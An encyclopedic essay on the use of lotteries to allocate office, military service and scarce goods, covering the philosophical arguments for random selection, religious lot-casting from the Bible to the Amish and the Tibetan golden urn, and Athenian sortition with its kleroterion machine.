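# Historical lotteries for political office, military service and scarce goods

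## What a lottery does and what it replaces

A lottery, also called drawing lots, is a procedure that decides who gets what by a chance event nobody controls. Communities have drawn lots to fill public offices, pick soldiers and jurors, divide land, and decide which patients get a scarce treatment or which children get a place at a popular school. The betting game of the same name is different, because it raises money and doesn't settle disputes. In *Taming Chance*, the social theorist Elster (1987) surveyed these practices and tentatively concluded that societies have used lots mostly to assign duties and burdens, and less often to hand out good things. He also thought lotteries were much rarer than the arguments for them would suggest. His explanation is that people want reasons for what they do, and would rather invent them than admit they have none.

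Filling a political office or panel by lot is called sortition. In *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone say they disagree about how broadly to use the word. Stone reserves it for choosing citizens for public office, while Dowlen applies it to any drawing of lots. The narrower sense is more useful because choosing magistrates by lot raises questions that allocating school places by lot does not.

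A lottery can use an event that isn't truly random, as long as the parties cannot predict its outcome. Elster borrows an example from a treatise of 1619, in which two travellers at a fork agree to follow the next bird that crosses their path. The bird's direction has causes, but neither traveller knows them. If one of them knew enough about birds to predict the direction, that traveller could use the knowledge to get the road they prefer. Elster's remedy is to let one traveller name the event and the other decide which outcome means which road. If they also choose an event that has already happened, but whose result neither knows, nobody can tamper with it.

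The people or names that go into a draw make up its pool. In an equal lottery, every member of the pool has the same chance. In a weighted lottery, some members have better chances than others under a stated rule. According to Elster, West German medical schools gave applicants points and made each applicant's chance of admission proportional to their points. A lottery can also be weighted by accident. A jury list in Atlantic City held about 180,000 names for 130,000 people, so almost 40 percent of those people had two chances of being on a jury.

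A lottery's result must also be legitimate, meaning that people accept it as binding, including those who lost. The losers are in an odd position, because nobody can tell them that the winner deserved it more. Elster remarks that equal chances seem fair before the coin lands, but that afterwards the loser may protest that nobody gave them a hearing. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that equal chances beforehand are not enough to answer that protest, and that it must also be true that the result could easily have gone the other way.

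### Ten coins and a house

Suppose a mother leaves 10 gold coins to her two children, who have equal claims. Each takes five. Tossing for all ten instead would be pointless, because each would still expect five on average but would risk getting nothing.

Now suppose she also leaves a house. A house is close to an indivisible good, one that claimants cannot split without losing its value. Dividing it with a wall may produce two bad houses. Ada and Ben could take turns, a year each. That suits a holiday cottage, but not a home that both need this winter, and it makes no sense for a transplant kidney. Even where turns work, somebody has to go first. Ada and Ben may well toss a coin to decide who does, but the loser would then wait a year rather than lose the house.

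Compensation is usually better than a coin toss. If the house is worth 120 coins to Ada and 100 to Ben, Ada can keep it and pay Ben 55, which leaves her 65 ahead and him 55 ahead. A toss would give each an even chance of the house, worth 60 on average to Ada and 50 to Ben, so any payment between 50 and 60 leaves both better off than a toss would. But Ada has only five coins. If she cannot borrow, they can sell the house to a stranger and split the price. However, they may each want this particular house because they grew up in it, and law or common decency forbids the sale of some other goods altogether. When splitting, taking turns, payment and sale are all ruled out, a coin toss is useful because it gives each person an equal chance of something they cannot share equally.

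Real inheritance rules mix these methods. Under the Danish law that Elster describes, heirs who want the same object draw lots for it, and the winner's share of the estate is then reduced by somewhat less than the object's market price. The winner gains only the difference by luck. Elster knew of no society that gave a whole estate to one heir by lot, although this would keep a farm in one piece and be fair to every child. He suspected the reason was that no heir would have time to prepare for running it.

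The Greeks seem to have followed the same logic. Malkin and Blok (2024), in *Drawing Lots*, find that lots were unnecessary wherever people could make shares exactly equal. The citizens of Siphnos, for example, gave each man an equal sum from the income of their gold mines. But Odysseus gives nine goats to every ship and still draws lots, because some goats are old and thin, and new settlers drew lots for plots of the same size because the soil varied. On this reading, the Greeks valued equal portions and used the lot to get them. There are few examples of exact division, and one of them, for the Athenian silver mine at Laurion, is a plan that the Athenians only considered. Still, the pattern fits the example of the two heirs. Many of these draws also had lower stakes than a toss for the house, because every participant received a share, while the loser of the toss gets nothing.

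Negotiated division, in which the claimants agree on shares, turns or compensation, works only among a few people who can meet and have something to trade. A thousand families applying for fifty school places need a rule instead, and a lottery is one of several they could use. Rotation works for an office that many people can hold in succession, but not for a treatment that a patient needs today. Election lets voters use what they know about the candidates, but it also gives the candidates a reason to flatter or bribe them. A queue is easy to run and needs no judge, though it favours whoever heard first or has time to wait. Sale gives the good to whoever will pay most, which is a fault if wealth has nothing to do with the claim. Sale can also be combined with chance, as when the United States government leased land for oil drilling and sold each person one lottery ticket per parcel.

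Elster spends most effort on selection by merit or need, which seems the natural choice but is hard to apply. He points out that "need" can refer to the person who would gain most from the good or the person who is worst off now, who may not be the same. A severe handicap, for example, may leave someone badly off and also limit how much any treatment can help. Merit is also hard to measure, since admission tests are often poor predictors of performance at school and in later work. Some comparisons are still possible, and Elster has no doubt that a kidney should go to a healthy young person before a patient who will die of cancer within the week.

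### The arguments for leaving it to chance

The philosopher Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asked when fairness requires a random choice. *Treating Broome Fairly*, by Piller, reconstructs his answer, which starts from claims. A claim is a reason for giving someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person. Fairness requires only that equal claims get equal treatment, so it would be perfectly fair to give the house to neither heir. That would be a waste, so tossing a coin is second best because it treats Ada and Ben equally in their chances, though not in the result. On Broome's view, one should toss only if the good of handing over the house outweighs the remaining unfairness.

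Piller distinguishes this argument from a simpler one that critics often confuse it with. Kornhauser and Sager held that a lottery divides the good into shares of probability, so with G units and P claimants, everyone receives a G/P chance. Piller objects that this doesn't really divide the good, because if Ada and Ben each get a half chance of a house, one of them still ends up with the whole house.

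When claims are unequal, Broome says that people should have satisfaction in proportion to the strength of their claims, which for an indivisible good suggests a weighted lottery. The usual objection to lotteries, that a draw excludes good reasons, applies here. Brad Hooker imagines one person who needs a medicine to save her life and another who needs it to save his little finger. Should the second have one chance in a thousand? In Elster's example, ten kidneys are available for ten old patients, who would each live 5 more years with one, and ten young patients, who would each live 20. If chances are proportional to the years gained, an old patient has one chance in five and a young one four in five, so on average two kidneys go to the old. That yields 170 years of life, compared with 200 if all ten went to the young, and two young people with stronger claims die. Elster doubts that the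 young patients' side would ever accept this.

Piller replies that Broome's theory counts unfair results as well as unfair chances. Passing over a much stronger claim is very unfair, so it is fairer to satisfy that claim outright and use lotteries only when claims are nearly equal. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, goes further and would count the fairness of a draw only once the outcome is as fair as possible. Broome himself holds, in *Kamm on fairness* (1998), that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five anyway. This leaves a good argument for lotteries between equal or nearly equal claims, though somebody still has to judge whether the claims are that close.

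The political theorists Peter Stone and Oliver Dowlen focus less on what claimants deserve than on what goes wrong when people choose. In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), Stone argues that a draw has a "sanitizing effect" because no reasons can influence it, so bribery, spite and family feeling cannot either. In *Sorting Out Sortition* (2009), Dowlen calls the same property "arationality" and treats it as the essential feature of the lot. It protects the selection itself but little else. As Delannoi and colleagues point out, a briber can approach the winners afterwards, unless they take office at once and someone controls access to them.

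The objection is plainest here, because the property that shuts out spite also shuts out competence. Neither man denies this. Dowlen argues that sortition is worth having where the advantages of an arational process outweigh its disadvantages, so the case for a lottery depends on how corrupt the alternative would be. Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, also observes that fair treatment shows only in the intentions of the person who allocates the good, not in the final allocation. If Ada gets the house, the result looks the same whether a coin or a friendly executor chose her, so Ben has to be able to watch the toss to know that it was fair.

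Elster argues that sometimes there is no best answer, because the candidates tie or no common scale exists for comparing them. More often, a best answer may exist but not be worth the search. In his example, two fit parents dispute custody of a child. A court could spend a year establishing which parent is slightly better, but the year of hostility would do the child more harm than the right verdict could undo, so it would be better to toss a coin early. Delannoi and colleagues report that Stone and Dowlen would class a lottery chosen merely because it is quick and cheap as a "weak" use, like using a knife as a paperweight. That may be so, but the lottery would still spare the child a year in court.

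Some critics call deciding by lot an abdication of responsibility. A more practical worry is how people will behave once they know that chance will decide. Elster grants that uncertainty can discourage both harmful and useful behavior. Nobody injures himself to escape military service if the injury will not change his odds, but nobody studies for a post assigned by lot either. Drawing lots for research grants would also change who applies, so it could be worse than peer review, even though peer review is expensive and unreliable.

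He rejects the popular argument that lotteries are kind because they spare the losers' self-respect. Suppose a teacher marked fifty papers correctly and then, to console the students with Bs, picked one A paper in ten at random and lowered it to a B. Students who knew that a correct ranking existed would demand their proper grades. Chance may console people when no good ranking is available, but that is a side effect and a poor reason to hold a draw.

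### Where the reasons come back in

Few lotteries leave everything to chance. Designers usually base some decisions on reasons, before or after the draw, and lotteries differ a good deal depending on when they make those decisions.

A draw from everyone comes closest to pure chance. It is particularly attractive in politics because the people chosen resemble the public, though Delannoi and colleagues say that the panel should have several hundred members and that the pool must be the whole population. A pool of volunteers does not meet the second condition. Suppose zealots make up 1 percent of a country and all of them volunteer, while only 5 percent of everybody else does. The zealots are then about 17 percent of the pool, and a fair draw will give them about the same share of the seats.

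When a lottery draws from a vetted pool, a scrutiny, meaning the vetting or vote that decides who enters the pool, first removes the unfit, and the lot then chooses among the rest. Elster favours this for jobs and school admissions, since little efficiency is lost if everyone in the pool is good enough. Athens, which came to fill most of its offices by lot, began with preselected groups and gradually moved towards drawing "from everyone", according to Malkin and Blok. The scrutiny is the weak point because it allows capture, which is control of a lottery's outcome by a group that controls its pool or its officials. If one family decides which ten names go into the bag and all ten are cousins, even a fair draw will select a member of the family.

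Lots can also pick the people who will vote. The chosen electors then argue and cast their ballots, so the final choice is still based on reasons. Juries work this way, and Venice used lots in electing its head of state, the doge. A would-be briber does not know whom to pay until the names are drawn, and by then the electors may already be locked in a room.

The last design, familiar from draft lotteries, is an order of call, a random ranking by which officials summon people until they have enough. Everyone gets a number, but the number alone doesn't determine who serves. If an army needs 200 recruits from 1,000 names and every man passes the medical examination, the man with number 201 stays at home. If the doctors reject half of those they examine, the officials will go down to about number 400, so whether the man with number 300 is called depends on how strict the doctors are with the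 299 men ahead of him.

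## Casting lots to learn God's choice

Many people who drew lots believed that God controlled the result. According to Proverbs 16:33, people cast the lot but every decision comes from the Lord. In *The Secularization of Chance*, Reeves (2015) takes this verse as a summary of how the ancient Israelites saw chance. The Israelites cast lots to choose Saul as their first king, to pick the goat for a sacrifice and to find a thief. Their neighbours had similar customs. Homer's warriors pray before shaking lots in a helmet, but historians disagree about how far later Greeks and Romans believed gods influenced their political draws.

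The largest biblical lottery divided the land of Canaan. In Numbers 26, after a census, God tells Moses to give large tribes more land and small tribes less, and also to divide the land by lot. The two orders seem to conflict, but a common reading is that a tribe's population set the size of its share and the lot set its location. Joshua 18 describes the procedure for the last seven tribes. Surveyors walked the country and wrote a description of it in seven parts, and Joshua then cast lots for the parts at the shrine of Shiloh.

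Even people who believed that God decided the lot could quarrel about their shares of land, and leaders could adjust them. The descendants of Joseph complained that they had received a single portion although they were so numerous, and Joshua told them to clear the forest in the hills. Judah's share was too big, so the tribe of Simeon received towns inside it.

A second proverb (18:18) recommends the lot because it ends disputes and keeps powerful rivals apart. It would do so even if God had no part in the result, provided the rivals agreed to abide by it. In Joshua 7, however, the lot is used to find whoever stole goods set aside for God, and this requires God to guide the result, since chance alone would pick an Israelite at random. The lot selects first a tribe, then a clan, then a household and finally a man, Achan, who confesses.

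### Matthias and the man who lost

In the New Testament's main example, the apostles needed a twelfth member to fill the office left vacant by the death of Judas (Acts 1). Peter said that the replacement must have been with them since John baptized Jesus, and the assembly put forward two men who qualified, Joseph Barsabbas and Matthias. They prayed to God, who knew everyone's heart, to show which of the two he had chosen. Then they cast lots, and Matthias was selected. In the terms used earlier, the assembly carried out a scrutiny, which left a pool of two for God to choose from.

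Barsabbas could not complain, as Elster's loser does, that nobody had given him a hearing, because he believed that God knew both candidates better than people could. God would also have had a reason for the choice, even if nobody learned it. Augustine, the most influential theologian of the early Western church, defended unequal fortunes in this way. As Reeves explains, he held that events seem random only because God's plan is hidden from us, and he mocked the Romans for worshipping Fortune, a goddess who gave her gifts blindly. Believers in a sacred lot can therefore trust that there is a reason for the result, which Elster says people always want, without anyone having to state it. But losing a sacred lot may also be harder to bear than losing a coin toss, because the loser has to accept that God preferred somebody else and cannot blame bad luck.

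### Aquinas on what a lot can do

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas distinguishes three kinds of lots by the question people use them to answer, in the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether divination by drawing lots is unlawful*. People cast lots of allotment to decide who is to have something, such as a possession, an honour or a punishment. They cast lots of consultation to decide what ought to be done, and lots of divination to learn what will happen.

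In *De Sortibus*, a letter to a friend, Aquinas considers what might determine the result of a lot. He rules out the stars and forbids any appeal to demons, which leaves God and chance. If the answer is chance, lots make sense only for dividing things. To explain why, he imagines people who think that nothing beyond human prudence governs human affairs. They have no use for a lot that advises or predicts, since they can learn nothing about the future from a random event, but they can still divide things by lot, leaving to fortune what reason cannot settle. Aquinas thinks their view of the world is false and impious. But he concedes that a dividing lot works without God, and he accuses people who use one in that spirit of nothing worse than vanity.

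Lots used for allotment can outlive the belief that God guides them. Ada and Ben can toss a coin to decide who gets their mother's house whether or not God guides it. One of Aquinas's examples of allotment is an exception. He includes lots cast to decide whom to punish when the culprit is unknown, but Achan's judges were trying to find out who was guilty, and chance could not have helped them do that.

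Aquinas says that people who leave the decision to God can sin in four ways. They may draw lots without necessity, which amounts to testing God, or without proper reverence. They may use holy texts to settle worldly business, as people did when they told fortunes from the pages of the Gospels. Or they may draw lots in church elections. He considers a lot necessary only when people cannot agree on a division by their own efforts.

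For cases of real need he borrows two examples from Augustine. In one, persecution threatens a town, and its clergy cannot agree who should stay with the people and who should flee so that some survive. In the other, you have something to give away that only one person can have, and two people have equal need of it and equal ties to you. Augustine says you could do nothing more just than draw lots. This is essentially Broome's argument about equal claims, made nearly sixteen centuries earlier, and Augustine doesn't mention God's choice in the passage.

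### Why the Church banned it

Christians had long worried about the precedent of Matthias. The Electronic Manipulus florum's *Sortilegium et diuinatio g* traces one warning through Gratian's collection of church law to Jerome, who wrote that the examples of Jonah and Matthias were no reason to trust in lots. Pope Honorius III (reigned 1216–1227) banned lots from church elections in a letter to a cathedral chapter. Canon lawyers filed the letter under soothsaying, where it still appears in *De sortilegis*, in González Téllez's commentary of 1690.

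The ban rested on the belief that the Holy Spirit already guided the Church's choices, not on a belief that lots are random. Aquinas, following the English monk Bede, argued that the apostles chose Matthias by lot before Pentecost, when the Spirit came to the Church. Afterwards they chose deacons by discussion and prayer, because the Spirit now guided their judgment. Drawing lots after Pentecost would therefore insult the Spirit.

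Like casting lots, church elections were meant to discover God's will, which is why the ideal was unanimity (Uckelman and Uckelman, *Strategy and Manipulation in Medieval Elections*). But electors also had human motives, and several papal elections in the thirteenth century dragged on for months or years. Drawing lots would have been much faster. Aquinas thought people should choose a secular ruler by careful judgment, but he considered a ruler chosen by lot more tolerable than endless quarrels, an exception he did not extend to bishops.

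The Russian city of Novgorod was Orthodox and did not answer to the pope. Uckelman and Uckelman report that between 1156 and 1471 it chose nine of its nineteen or twenty-one bishops and archbishops by lot, generally from three nominees. God was supposed to pick the most suitable man, but the city still had to guard against cheating by the person who drew the lot.

### Gataker's ordinary chance

In England the argument was about games. The Puritan minister James Balmford held that God specially decides the result of every lot, so people who threw dice for fun, or even tossed a coin before a match, were summoning God for no good reason. Thomas Gataker, another clergyman, replied in a 1619 treatise, which is the source of Elster's two travellers at the fork.

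Gataker thought that providence was at work in a lot, but no more than in other events. He noted that Jesus, in the parable of the Good Samaritan, says a priest came down the road "by chance". The preacher Daniel Featley made the same point in a letter printed in Gataker's *A Just Defence of Certain Passages in a former Treatise* (1623). Featley argued that God's providence was equally present in the fall of a die, the fall of a quoit and the flight of an arrow. If so, a lot contains no special message, and people can use lots in games without profaning anything.

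Jordan (2022), in *Chance, Lots, and Games*, calls Gataker's view a more naturalistic alternative to Balmford's. It made some lots easier to defend and others harder. In the chapter list that Brooks printed in 1813, Gataker finds ordinary lots lawful, with cautions, and lots that seek hidden knowledge unlawful. One of his cautions is that a state should not use a lot where the wrong result would harm the public, because the draw cannot identify the right choice. Someone who believed that God picked the winner would not need this rule.

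Gataker remained a believer, which fits Reeves's argument that chance did not lose its sacred meaning simply because people stopped believing in God. Their picture of the natural world changed, and from the later seventeenth century mathematicians could calculate how often a result would come up, which made it hard to see that result as God's choice.

### Copts, Amish and Moravians

Some churches never gave up casting lots. The Coptic Orthodox Church, the main church of Egypt, chose its pope this way in 2012, as the theologian Liborius Lumma describes in Pray Tell's *There Is a Lot Behind*. A committee of nine bishops and nine laypeople listed 17 eligible men, then cut the list to seven and later to five. More than 2,400 clergy, monks and laypeople voted, and three names went forward. After weeks of prayer and fasting, a blindfolded boy drew one of three folded papers, and Bishop Tawadros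 became Pope Tawadros II.

Lumma, a Catholic, imagined what this would be like for those involved. The winner would always know that two others had an equal claim to the office. The losers would not really be losers, since the community had approved them too and they merely "happened not to be drawn". The electors would have little reason to campaign for a favourite. This is conjecture, and Lumma admits that he knows little about the Coptic Church. Nearly all of it would hold even if God did not guide the boy's hand. The losers' consolation comes from the vote that approved them. A faction would also concentrate its efforts on that vote, because getting one of its men into the last three gives it a one-in-three chance of the papacy, and getting all three makes the draw irrelevant.

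The Amish, a group of Protestant farming communities in North America, choose their ministers in a similar way. Members file past a church leader and whisper a name, and every man who gets enough votes, often two or three, enters the lot. The leaders put a slip of paper with a Bible verse into a hymnbook and set it among identical ones, with one book for each candidate. Each man takes a book, and the bishop opens them and immediately ordains the man whose book contains the slip. The post is unpaid, usually lasts for life, and comes on top of a farm or a job. Men promise at baptism to accept it if the lot falls on them. Families often weep for the man chosen, and few of the others are disappointed. The practice supports Elster's observation that societies have used lots mostly to assign burdens.

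The elders of the Moravian Church, a Protestant church renewed at Herrnhut in Saxony in the 1720s, consulted the lot about appointments, missions, admissions and marriages. When a man wished to marry, he went to the elders, who prayed and drew a slip that was marked yes, marked no or left blank. A no ended the match, and a blank meant that they should wait or had asked the wrong question. After a yes, the elders took the proposal to the woman, who could still refuse.

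Members came to resent the marriage lot, especially in America. Some couples drew a no, married anyway and had to leave, so congregations lost young people. Some members argued that only people who sincerely believed Christ answered through the lot should use it, and that many no longer believed this. Others thought their own affections, after prayer, were at least as good a sign of God's will as a slip of paper. A general synod released most members from the marriage lot in 1818, and the church abandoned the last official uses of the lot in 1889.

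Aquinas's categories may explain why the Moravian lot was less durable. The Copts and the Amish use lots to assign an office among candidates the community has already approved. The Moravians used theirs to consult God, often on questions about which the people concerned had strong views and good information. A couple in love who drew a no had to believe that the answer came from God or conclude that chance was keeping them apart. Three churches are too few to prove the point, and the Amish have kept many other old customs that the Moravians dropped.

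### The golden urn

Tibetan Buddhists believe that certain great lamas are reborn as children, whom searchers identify by signs, visions and tests. In 1793, after sending an army to expel Nepalese invaders from Tibet, the Qianlong emperor of China's Qing dynasty took control of the final choice by ordering that it be made by lot. Officials were to write the candidates' names and birth dates on slips, put them in a golden urn and, after days of prayer, draw one before a sacred statue in Lhasa while the emperor's representatives watched. If the search had found only one boy, they were to add a blank slip, and if they drew the blank, they had to search again.

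Qianlong complained that noble families had been arranging for reincarnations to be found among their own relatives. By his account, the urn was meant to stop this. It also gave his officials a place at the ceremony and the power to waive it. The Qing court excused some Dalai Lamas from the draw, including the thirteenth, and the Chinese Republic excused the fourteenth in 1940.

Chinese authorities used the urn again in November 1995 to choose the Panchen Lama, the second-best-known figure in the Dalai Lama's school of Buddhism. The Dalai Lama, in exile in India, had already recognised a six-year-old, Gedhun Choekyi Nyima. The authorities took the boy away, and he has not appeared in public since. The draw selected Gyaincain Norbu. Arjia Rinpoche, an abbot who attended and later fled to the United States, said an official had told him that someone padded the winning slip's pouch so that it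 stood higher than the others. Even a fair draw would not have satisfied the Dalai Lama's followers, because the authorities had excluded their candidate.

The Dalai Lama doesn't object to lots as such. Tibetans have their own method, in which a lama rolls names into balls of dough and turns them in a bowl until one falls out. In a 2011 statement he said that Tibetans had no faith in the golden urn because it was imposed on them, but that if people used it honestly it might be comparable to the dough balls. On 2 July 2025, shortly before his ninetieth birthday, he announced that he would have a successor and that only the Gaden Phodrang Trust, a foundation set up by his office, could recognise the child. China's foreign ministry answered the same day that the choice must go through the urn and be approved by the central government.

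## Athens: most offices filled by lot

Athens was a democracy, with short interruptions, from about 508 to 322 BC. Adult male citizens, but not women, slaves or foreign residents, could speak and vote in the Assembly, which decided major questions such as war and peace. Citizens chosen by lot did most of the other work, such as preparing the Assembly's business, collecting taxes, inspecting markets, guarding prisoners and judging lawsuits. The fullest account is *The Athenian Constitution*, a treatise of the later fourth century BC by Aristotle or possibly one of his pupils.

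In the *Politics*, Aristotle says that people regard the lot as democratic and election as oligarchic, meaning that it favours rule by a few. Montesquieu and Rousseau repeated the idea in the eighteenth century. Lane (2024), in *Democracy*, explains that people who hold an election admit that some people are better than others for some purpose, whereas Greek democrats thought that nobody had a greater right to rule than anyone else. They would have liked to have no rulers at all, and the next best thing was to take turns ruling.

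### From forty candidates to anyone who came forward

Aristotle says that Solon, who reformed the constitution around 594 BC, introduced the lot for choosing the nine archons, the city's chief magistrates. Athens then had four tribes. Each chose ten candidates, and the city drew the nine archons by lot from those forty.

Historians disagree about whether this happened. Malkin and Blok accept it. Demont (2010), in *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece*, points out that Aristotle seems to say the opposite in the *Politics*, and that later Athenians credited Solon with many reforms that were not his. Opponents of the fourth-century democracy also had a motive for the story, since it let them claim that Solon, its founder, had drawn lots only among a select few. Demont thinks such a draw is plausible but would not have been democratic. Forty men of good family drawing lots for nine posts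 resemble Homer's warriors, who drew lots to decide which of the best fighters would face Hector.

Around 508 BC another reformer, Cleisthenes, replaced the four tribes with ten. He grouped the demes, the villages and neighbourhoods where citizens registered, into thirty districts. Each new tribe received one district near the city, one on the coast and one inland, all assigned by lot. Each tribe therefore mixed men who mostly didn't know each other, which made it harder for noble families to control a tribe through their neighbours and dependants. Voters elected the archons for the next two decades. In 487 BC the Athenians began to draw them by lot, tribe by tribe, from 500 candidates the demes had selected.

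Choosing archons by lot didn't obviously make Athens more democratic. Voters had been able to elect an archon who sympathised with them, but now they could only help to choose the pool of candidates for the draw. Elections for the post had once been dangerous, though. Aristotle reports that a century earlier the factions had twice been unable to elect an archon, and that Damasias, once elected, stayed in office for two years and two months until his opponents drove him out. A draw gave factions less to fight over, and ambitious men turned to the post of general, which was still elected.

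From 457 BC, men from the third of the four property classes could also become archons. The poorest class never gained the legal right, but Athenians stopped enforcing some property requirements. For example, the treasurers of Athena legally had to come from the richest class, but Aristotle says that a man drawn for the post served "even though he be quite a poor man". Athenians also eventually stopped choosing archon candidates by judgment. Instead, each tribe drew ten names by lot and then drew again among the ten.

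The demes once filled some of the lesser posts, and Aristotle says that they sold them. The Athenians therefore moved those draws to the tribes, which were larger and harder to bribe, and left the demes only the council seats and the dockyard guards. A candidate could still manipulate an honest draw by keeping others out of it. The orator Aeschines accused his rival Demosthenes, perhaps slanderously, of bribing fellow demesmen not to stand for the council so that the lot would fall on him.

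### Twelve hundred officials a year

The council had 500 members, fifty from each tribe, and met every working day to prepare what the Assembly would vote on. Another 6,000 citizens, also drawn by lot, made up the year's list of jurors. Aristotle adds that there were about 700 magistrates at home and 700 abroad, though the second figure may be a copyist's error.

Many historians found even the first 700 too high and preferred an estimate of about 350. Hansen (1980), in *Seven Hundred Archai in Classical Athens*, defended the figure of 700. Following Athenian law, he counted as a magistrate any citizen over thirty who was chosen by lot or by show of hands, served for more than thirty days, and faced an examination before taking office and an audit afterwards. Aristotle lists about 320 of these besides the council. His list is clearly incomplete, since inscriptions and speeches add at least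 ninety more, including the navy's dockyard board of ten men in charge of the warships. That makes a little over 400 known posts. Hansen infers the rest of the 700 from how patchy the records are.

Hansen's figure comes to about 1,200 officials a year, including the council. Lane estimates that about one-twelfth were elected, which would mean 100 elected and 1,100 drawn by lot. Demont thinks Athens had at least 30,000 male citizens. Over thirty years the council alone had 15,000 places to fill, and nobody could serve on it more than twice, so at least 7,500 different men must have served. Each day a different councillor, drawn by lot, became president, the highest position in the state, and kept the public seal and the keys to the sanctuaries that held the treasure. No man could be president twice, so about 350 of the 500 councillors had a turn each year.

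Athenians elected their ten generals, the other army commanders, the military treasurer, the commissioners of the fund for public festivals and the superintendent of the water supply. Aristotle writes in the *Politics* that democracies fill offices by lot except those that need experience and skill. An anonymous critic of Athens, known as the Old Oligarch, wrote that the common people know they are better off leaving command of the army to more capable men. Generals could also serve repeatedly, as Pericles did fifteen times, so that a city at war did not have to lose a good commander at the end of the year. Treasurers chosen by lot looked after Athena's gold and counted it in front of the council, work that required honesty more than talent.

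Elections did not guarantee skill, however. Aristotle complains that in the middle of the fifth century voters chose generals for their family's standing, and that these generals' inexperience led to two or three thousand deaths on a single expedition. Elections also favoured the rich. Of the 631 elections whose winner historians can identify, 61 percent went to members of the small group wealthy enough to pay for warships and choruses.

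### The allotment machine

Aristotle describes the draw for jurors as it worked around 330 BC. Each juror had a ticket with his name, his father's name, his deme and one of the first ten letters of the Greek alphabet, which marked his section within the tribe. On a court day he went to his tribe's entrance and dropped the ticket into the chest for his section. A servant shook the chests, and the archon drew one ticket from each. The man whose ticket was drawn became the ticket-hanger for that chest and slotted its tickets, one below another, into a column bearing the same letter. Aristotle explains that ticket-hangers were chosen by lot because a permanent one might have tampered with the results.

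The columns were on a kleroterion, an upright slab with rows of slots and a tube down one side. Scholars thought the word meant a room until the archaeologist Sterling Dow identified some odd marble blocks as the machines and published his reconstruction in 1937. Each tribe had two machines with five columns each, so every row held five tickets, one from each of five sections. The archon poured black and white dice into the tube, one white die for every five jurors he needed and a black one for each remaining row. The dice were probably balls rather than cubes, according to DFG 3D-Viewer's *Kleroterion Rekonstruktionsbericht* (2023). He then released them one at a time, one for each row. All five men in a row were selected if its die was white and went home if it was black.

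The selected men still did not know which case they would hear. Each drew a counter with the letter of a court and showed it to the archon, who dropped the man's ticket into that court's chest. An attendant gave him a staff in the court's colour, so that he would stand out in any other court. Further draws assigned the presiding magistrates to the courts and picked the jurors who ran the water clock and counted the votes. Aristotle says the purpose was to stop anyone from gathering jurors of his choice in a particular court.

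Suppose that 100 men of one tribe have hung their tickets in 5 columns and 20 rows, and that the archon needs 25 jurors. He needs five rows, so he uses 5 white dice and 15 black ones. Each row has 5 chances in 20 of a white die. Since a man is selected exactly when his row is, his chance is also one in four, the same as if the archon had drawn 25 names from a bag. (This ignores the ticket-hangers, who served automatically.)

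The machine selected or rejected the five men in a row together, so all five had a one in four chance of serving. If the archon had drawn 25 separate names from a bag, five particular men would all have been selected only about once in 1,400 draws. Friends who wanted to sit on the same jury would therefore have benefited from sharing a row, but they could hardly arrange it. Men from the same section were in the same column, so they could never share a row. Five friends from different sections would share one only once in 160,000 attempts, because the tickets were shaken in their chests and, once the first was in place, each of the other four had one chance in 20 of landing in the same row. Even then, the counters would probably send them to different courts. The machine carried this small risk, but it let the archon deal with 100 men by releasing 20 dice.

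CNRS News showed two researchers, Nicolas Bresch and Liliane Rabatel, operating a reconstruction with 85 tickets in 17 rows. They used 3 white and 14 black cubes to select 15 people, and released the cubes one at a time by sliding two small inserts in and out of the tube.

Parts of the procedure remain obscure. *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria* points out that Aristotle never explains how jurors got their section letters, and that several rounds of chance seem redundant. Dow wondered why a machine built to save time had five columns rather than ten. The paper proposes that local officials gave out the letters by deme, so that each row of five would include men from the city, the coast and the country. It also finds hints in comedy that some jurors carried several tickets with different letters to improve their chances, which may be why the Athenians kept adding steps. The argument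 is ingenious but relies heavily on jokes. The physical evidence is also incomplete, because the stone machines date from around 164 BC and those of Aristotle's time, which were probably wooden, have not survived.

### What kept a bad draw from doing much harm

Athenians drew lots only among men who had volunteered, so the pool did not include every citizen. Pay helped poorer men to volunteer for some duties. Jurors received three obols a day and councillors five. But Hansen (2014), in *Misthos for Magistrates in Fourth-Century Athens?*, argues that most magistrates served without regular pay after 403 BC. If so, a poor man could more easily afford to be a juror than a market inspector.

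Every official then faced an examination before taking office. For the archons, examiners asked who the man's parents and grandfathers were, where his family tombs stood, and whether he treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had served on campaign. Then they asked whether anyone wished to accuse him. The questions concerned his citizenship and character, not his ability to do the job. Because the examination came after the draw, hostile examiners could reject a man they disliked but couldn't decide who replaced him.

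Terms lasted a year, and a citizen could hold each civilian office only once, except that he could serve on the council twice. Most magistrates worked on boards of ten, usually with one man from each tribe. Suppose that one volunteer in ten is hopeless with money. If Athens drew a single treasurer, it would get a hopeless one about one year in ten. A board of ten would have about a 65 percent chance of including at least one such man, but such men would be a majority only about once in 7,000 draws. Each member also had nine colleagues who could report him.

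In each of the ten periods of the official year, the Assembly voted on whether the magistrates were doing their duties properly. Ten auditors, also drawn by lot, examined the magistrates' accounts at the end of the year, and any citizen could bring a complaint. An official convicted of embezzlement or of taking bribes had to repay ten times the sum. These checks and penalties must have discouraged some honest men from volunteering, as well as some dishonest ones.

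### Where the officials came from

Election and lot brought different people into office. In *From the Whole Citizen Body?* (2007), Claire Taylor compared the share of officials who came from different demes with those demes' share of council seats, which was roughly proportional to population. Demes within about two hours' walk of the city had a quarter of the seats. If distance made no difference, they should also have supplied about a quarter of the generals, treasurers and other officials.

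| Group | Method | From demes near the city | Expected | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generals | Vote | 41 of 111 | 27.9 | 8.19 |
| Council secretaries before 363 BC | Vote | 24 of 63 | 15.9 | 5.60 |
| Candidates for ostracism | Vote | 47 of 102 | 25.7 | 23.72 |
| Treasurers | Lot | 67 of 250 | 62.9 | 0.36 |
| Council secretaries after 363 BC | Lot | 5 of 32 | 8.1 | 1.54 |
| Jurors | Lot | 17 of 73 | 18.4 | 0.13 |

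Chi-square measures how far the actual numbers are from the expected ones. It would exceed 3.84 by chance alone less than one time in twenty. It is below 3.84 for all three groups chosen by lot and above 3.84 for all three chosen by vote, including the candidates for ostracism, a vote to send a prominent man into exile.

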